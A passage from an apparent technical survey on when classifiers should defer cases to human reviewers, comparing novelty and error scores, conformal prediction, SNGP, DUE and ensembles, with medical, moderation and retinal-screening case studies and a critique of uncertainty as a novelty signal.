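combined accuracy = model accuracy + review budget × review efficiency

Review efficiency is the share of reviewed cases that the model got wrong. If a model is right on 90% of cases, reviewers see 10% of them, and the model was wrong on 40% of those, the combined accuracy is 94%. This assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. If they are wrong on a share e of the cases they see, the gain in accuracy is the share of cases reviewed multiplied by (review efficiency − e). Deferral therefore lowers accuracy if reviewers are wrong more often than the model on those cases.

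### When the better novelty detector catches fewer errors

Suppose a model receives 10,000 cases, of which 9,500 are familiar and 500 are novel. If it gets 4% of the familiar cases and 60% of the novel ones wrong, it makes 380 errors on familiar cases and 300 on novel ones.

A novelty score flags 80% of the novel cases and 4% of the familiar ones, for a total of 780 reviews. Within each group, it flags right and wrong predictions equally often. A second score ranks cases by how likely the model is to be wrong. With the same number of reviews, it catches half of the errors on familiar cases and 40% of the errors on novel ones.

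| How the operator picks 780 cases | Familiar errors caught | Novel errors caught | Total caught | Error rate among kept cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 30 | 23 | 53 | 6.8% |
| By novelty | 15 | 240 | 255 | 4.6% |
| By likely error | 190 | 120 | 310 | 4.0% |

The novelty score does far better than random selection, but it misses almost all of the errors on familiar cases, which outnumber those on novel cases. The error score catches 55 more errors overall, even though it misses most of those on novel cases.

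The order depends on the numbers. The novelty score would catch more errors, or prevent more harm, if any one of these changes held and everything else stayed the same:

- The model is wrong on more than about 87% of the novel cases. This is certain if they all belong to unknown classes.
- Novel cases make up more than about 7% of the workload instead of 5%.
- The error rate on familiar cases is below about 2.7%.
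- The error score catches fewer than about 22% of the novel errors. Feature collapse could cause this by making the model confident about novel inputs.
- An uncaught error on a novel case does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as one on a familiar case.

An operator rarely knows these numbers in advance. The held-out set usually contains only familiar cases, and on those the novelty score in this example is no better than chance at finding errors. The error score would therefore look better on such a set, even where the novelty score would work better in use.

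### Rules with two signals

The two scores catch different errors, so an operator could defer every case that either one flags. This would catch at least 430 of the 680 errors but could require up to 1,560 reviews. A better rule would compare the two scores on a common scale.

*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives such a rule from three costs: a for keeping a familiar case that the model gets wrong, b for keeping a novel case, and c for deferring a familiar case. Let r(x) be the chance that the model is wrong if x is familiar, and let g(x) be the density of novel inputs at x divided by the density of familiar ones. Keeping x then costs a × r(x) + b × g(x) for every familiar case at that point, while deferring it costs c. The best rule is to defer when

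a × r(x) + b × g(x) > c

The score depends only on the chance of error if b is zero, as in Chow's 1970 rule, and only on novelty if a is zero. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) starts from three different objectives and also finds that the best score is a weighted sum of r and g.

This rule charges the full cost b for every novel case the model keeps, even if the prediction is right. That suits unknown classes, but not the infrared dog that the classifier labels correctly. If only errors matter, the two signals combine into a single probability:

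chance of error = P(familiar) × (error rate if familiar) + P(novel) × (error rate if novel)

With the error rates from the example, an otherwise ordinary input with a 50% chance of being novel has a 32% chance of error. An ambiguous input with a 2% chance of being novel and a 40% error rate if familiar has a 40% chance of error overall, so the ambiguous input should go to a reviewer first.

Both g(x) and P(novel) depend on what the novel inputs look like, which nobody knows. DDU's feature density estimates only how common an input is among familiar ones. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example of how this can mislead. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution centred at 0, and novel ones a normal distribution centred at 2, both with a variance of 1. The points −2 and 2 have the same familiar density, so they get the same density score. But a novel input is 7.4 times as likely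 as a familiar one to have the value 2, and only 0.0025 times as likely to have the value −2. Using density alone amounts to assuming that novel inputs are spread evenly over feature space.

A simpler option is to let the more worrying signal decide. *Unified Classification and Rejection* (2023) trains a classifier that gives a probability p₁ to p_K for each known class and p_novel for none of them, and uses the confidence score

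min(1 − p_novel, largest pᵢ + ε)

The novelty term affects the score only because of the small constant ε. The class probabilities add up to 1 − p_novel, so the largest can never exceed that total. Without ε, the score would always equal the largest class probability.

Li and colleagues added a rescaled Mahalanobis score to softmax confidence. On some networks, the sum detected textures better than either score alone, but it had no clear advantage on plants and animals or on other unknown objects. The main reason to combine the signals for deferral is to catch errors on familiar inputs as well as detect novel ones, but the study tested only novelty detection.

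### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction, which can limit false alarms on a robot, can also determine when a classifier should defer. The threshold q comes from held-out cases in the same way, but the score for each case is now 1 minus the probability the model gave the true class. For a new case, the classifier returns the set of all classes with a probability of at least 1 − q. The system answers if the set contains exactly one label and defers otherwise. With a 5% error limit, the set contains the true label at least 95% of the time, however poor the model is, but a poor model returns larger sets and so defers more often.

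The guarantee covers all the cases together, so the error rate can be higher among the cases the model answers. Suppose there are two classes and 100 patients, and the system defers 40 patients because their sets contain both labels, so those sets must include the true one. If five sets miss the true label, all five belong to the other 60 patients, whose error rate is 8.3%, compared with 5% overall.

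*Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of this kind called TRUECAM. It uses SNGP to distinguish two types of lung cancer on microscope slides, discards ambiguous regions of each slide, and applies conformal prediction to the result. Patients whose prediction sets contain both types are referred to pathologists. With a 95% guarantee, the system deferred about 15 patients, and the number of misclassified patients fell from 14 to fewer than 4, partly because the underlying classifier was more accurate than the ordinary network. When SNGP was tested with a 99% guarantee but without discarding regions, the error rate was about 1% over all patients and 1.9% among those who received a single answer.

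The guarantee also requires exchangeability, which means the new case and the held-out cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. Novel inputs violate this condition. If a patient has a cancer that is not on the model's list, no set of labels from the list can be right. When Zhang and colleagues gave the system equal numbers of lung cancer patients and patients with other cancers, the share of sets containing the true label fell to 47.8%. That is close to the 47.5% expected if the sets were right for 95% of the lung cancer patients and none of the others.

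Zhang and colleagues therefore put a novelty detector in front of the classifier. When it caught 99% of the patients with other cancers, it also flagged 39% of those with lung cancer. With 100 patients in each group, it would send 138 of the 200 to pathologists before the classifier made any predictions. A further step enlarged the label sets to allow for novel cases that escape the detector. This kept coverage near 95% across a broad range of mixtures but led to more deferrals. The right allowance depends on how many novel cases escape, and testing on known types of cancer cannot show how many would escape if the fault or disease were unexpected.

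SNGP alone improved novelty detection modestly, raising the AUROC from 0.876 for the ordinary network to 0.898. It rose to 0.949 when the system also discarded ambiguous regions. For these models, class probabilities detected novel slides better than the Gaussian process variance did. The study did not include an ensemble for comparison, partly because a slide can contain thousands of image tiles and every network in the ensemble would have to process each one.

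### Deferral tests with ensembles

van Amersfoort and colleagues tested DUE on medical decisions, using about 750 records from a study of infant health. The model predicts each individual's outcome with and without a treatment. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect, and the variance of that difference is the uncertainty. If no similar individual received the treatment, the data cannot show what it would do, and an expert should decide.

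The table shows the prediction error for the cases the model kept. In the harder version of the test, the new individuals differed more from those in the training data.

| Test | Method | Random deferral | Deferral by uncertainty | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 10% deferred | DUE | 0.91 | 0.48 | 47% |
| Standard, 10% deferred | Ensemble of five | 1.14 | 0.76 | 33% |
| Harder, 50% deferred | DUE | 1.63 | 1.05 | 36% |
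| Harder, 50% deferred | Ensemble of five | 1.74 | 1.19 | 32% |

van Amersfoort and colleagues present this as evidence of better uncertainty. Part of DUE's lead comes from better predictions, since it also had the lower error under random deferral. But its uncertainty produced a larger relative reduction too, especially in the standard test.

The task suits a distance-based method unusually well because the inputs are a short list of measurements rather than pixels, and the main danger is a lack of similar individuals in the data. The test compares predictions with the true average effect, so random variation in individual outcomes doesn't count as error and only epistemic uncertainty matters.

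Content moderation is a harder test because some comments are genuinely ambiguous. Kivlichan and colleagues trained BERT models to recognize toxic comments in Wikipedia discussions, then applied them to comments from about 50 news sites. They compared SNGP with an ensemble of ten networks. They simulated a moderator who labelled every reviewed comment correctly.

On the news sites, SNGP was better than the ensemble at identifying its own errors, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.366 compared with 0.348. But the ensemble was better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.785 compared with 0.770. The combined system benefits from both abilities. Ensembles did best overall, with an ensemble of SNGPs first on Wikipedia and an ordinary ensemble first on the news sites.

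A common strategy is to send moderators the comments with the highest predicted toxicity, p. Kivlichan and colleagues instead ranked comments by p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0.5. On Wikipedia, this change improved the combined system of model and moderators more than any change of model. It also raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points, although ranking by toxicity did as well when moderators could review a large share of the comments.

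Hofman and colleagues measured error against coverage for ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and summarized each curve by its average accuracy over all rejection rates. The ensemble scored 0.935, DDU 0.928, an ordinary network 0.927 and SNGP 0.892. Switching from the ordinary network to the ensemble would therefore raise average accuracy by less than one percentage point, while switching to SNGP would lower it by more than three. Part of SNGP's deficit may come from lower accuracy before any rejection. Hofman and colleagues suggest deep ensembles for anyone who needs a single method for error avoidance, novelty detection and active learning.

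### Deferral on data from elsewhere

Band and colleagues trained networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, from American photographs of the retina. They then tested the networks on photographs from India, taken with different equipment. The comparison includes ensembles and several Bayesian methods, but no distance-based single-pass estimator. The table shows results for the cases the model kept after referring 0%, 50% or 70% to an expert. AUROC measures how well the model ranks diseased eyes above healthy ones.

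| Method | AUROC at 0%, 50% and 70% | Accuracy at 0%, 50% and 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.922, 0.801, 0.554 | 86.2%, 87.6%, 85.4% |
| Ensemble of three | 0.942, 0.912, 0.674 | 87.5%, 92.4%, 90.1% |
| Mean-field variational network | 0.914, 0.938, 0.930 | 84.1%, 92.1%, 92.7% |

When the ensemble referred 70% of the cases, its AUROC rose from 0.903 to 0.950 on American photographs but fell to 0.674 on Indian ones. Band and colleagues conclude that for most methods, referring cases by uncertainty was no better than referring them at random.

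The accuracy figures don't support such a strong conclusion, because random referral would have left the ensemble's accuracy at about 87.5%. AUROC can fall while accuracy rises if the model keeps few diseased eyes and is confidently wrong about some of them. Suppose 90 healthy and 10 diseased eyes remain, and the model gives five of the diseased eyes the lowest scores of all. Accuracy can be 95% while AUROC is only 0.5. Those five errors matter most in a screening programme, so the fall in AUROC is still a serious warning.

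The mean-field variational network, which learns a normal distribution for each weight, was the only one of the three whose AUROC did not fall. Its AUROC on the American photographs was one of the lowest of any method, so someone comparing the methods on a held-out set from the United States would have had no reason to choose it.

Deferral worked better under a milder shift, where the networks trained on eyes with at most moderate disease and the test images showed severe disease. Accuracy then rose steadily with the referral rate. Severe disease often looks like a stronger version of moderate disease, so the features the networks had learned were still relevant.

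Mardhani (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, tested an SNGP-style output layer on the frozen features of RETFound, a model pretrained on retinal images. On 366 photographs from the Indian dataset it was trained on, the layer missed three diseased eyes. When it deferred the 73 most uncertain photographs, it missed none among the rest.

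That result is less impressive than it sounds, because it involves only three errors and the clinic could also have avoided them by lowering the probability at which the model calls an eye diseased. The lower cutoff produced 67 false alarms. Deferral sent about 48 healthy eyes to a human and left 14 false alarms among the cases the model kept. If a specialist examines every suspected case anyway, they see about 62 healthy eyes with deferral and 67 with the lower cutoff.

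On a second dataset of retinal photographs, the same output layer missed 616 diseased eyes. Deferring the most uncertain 20% of photographs reduced the misses to 519, a drop of 16%, whereas deferring 20% at random would be expected to catch about 20% of them. Ranking the photographs by the layer's variance instead caught 22%. Mardhani did not transfer an ordinary output layer between the datasets, so SNGP may not be the cause of these poor results. A Bayesian output layer trained on the second dataset did much better, and deferring 20% of photographs cut its misses from 129 to 72.

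In both eye studies, the failure did not show up in results on familiar data. An operator could detect it by sending reviewers a small random sample of the cases the model keeps. This uses part of the review budget but measures the error rate under current conditions without relying on the uncertainty score.

### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues object that softmax confidence reflects doubt about which known label applies, which is not the same as novelty. Distance scores have a similar problem. An input's features can be far from the training features even if it comes from the same distribution, or close to them even if it comes from a different one. Either kind of score can therefore be wrong about novelty even when the method works as intended.

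Label uncertainty can be high for familiar images and low for unfamiliar ones. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects and have more than one valid label, so the model should be uncertain about them even though they are familiar. Uncertainty scores separated these photographs from unknown objects with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about familiar photographs.

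The argument has also been extended to ensembles and Bayesian methods. As familiar data grows without limit, a model's weights become fully determined and its epistemic uncertainty vanishes, even though novel inputs still exist. In a test with a Bayesian output layer and three classes of photographs, novelty detection got worse as the training set grew.

Adding an "unknown" class doesn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class. It correctly treated bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

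A defender of these methods could reply that deferral should depend on whether the model is likely to be wrong and a human would do better, rather than on whether the input is novel. Flagging a photograph with several valid labels counts as a false alarm in novelty detection, but the photograph may still be worth reviewing. One of Li and colleagues' language tests also measures novelty detection rather than deferral. They trained a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another and treated a second collection of such sentence pairs as novel. The detectors accepted over 95% of the new pairs, which was the right decision if the model judged those pairs correctly. Li and colleagues say that many applications need models that cope with mild shifts in the data rather than flag them.

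The argument about unlimited data doesn't apply to DUE, because DUE's variance stays high in empty regions of feature space. The high variance helps only if the feature extractor places novel inputs in those regions.

A score can be useful without measuring novelty itself. In the worked example, the novelty score caught nearly five times as many errors as random selection, and the error score caught even more. Li and colleagues show that such scores have no general guarantee, but a particular score's value depends on how many errors it catches per review. Their objection is hardest to answer when features collapse and the model is also confidently wrong, because no combination of distance and confidence can help in those cases.
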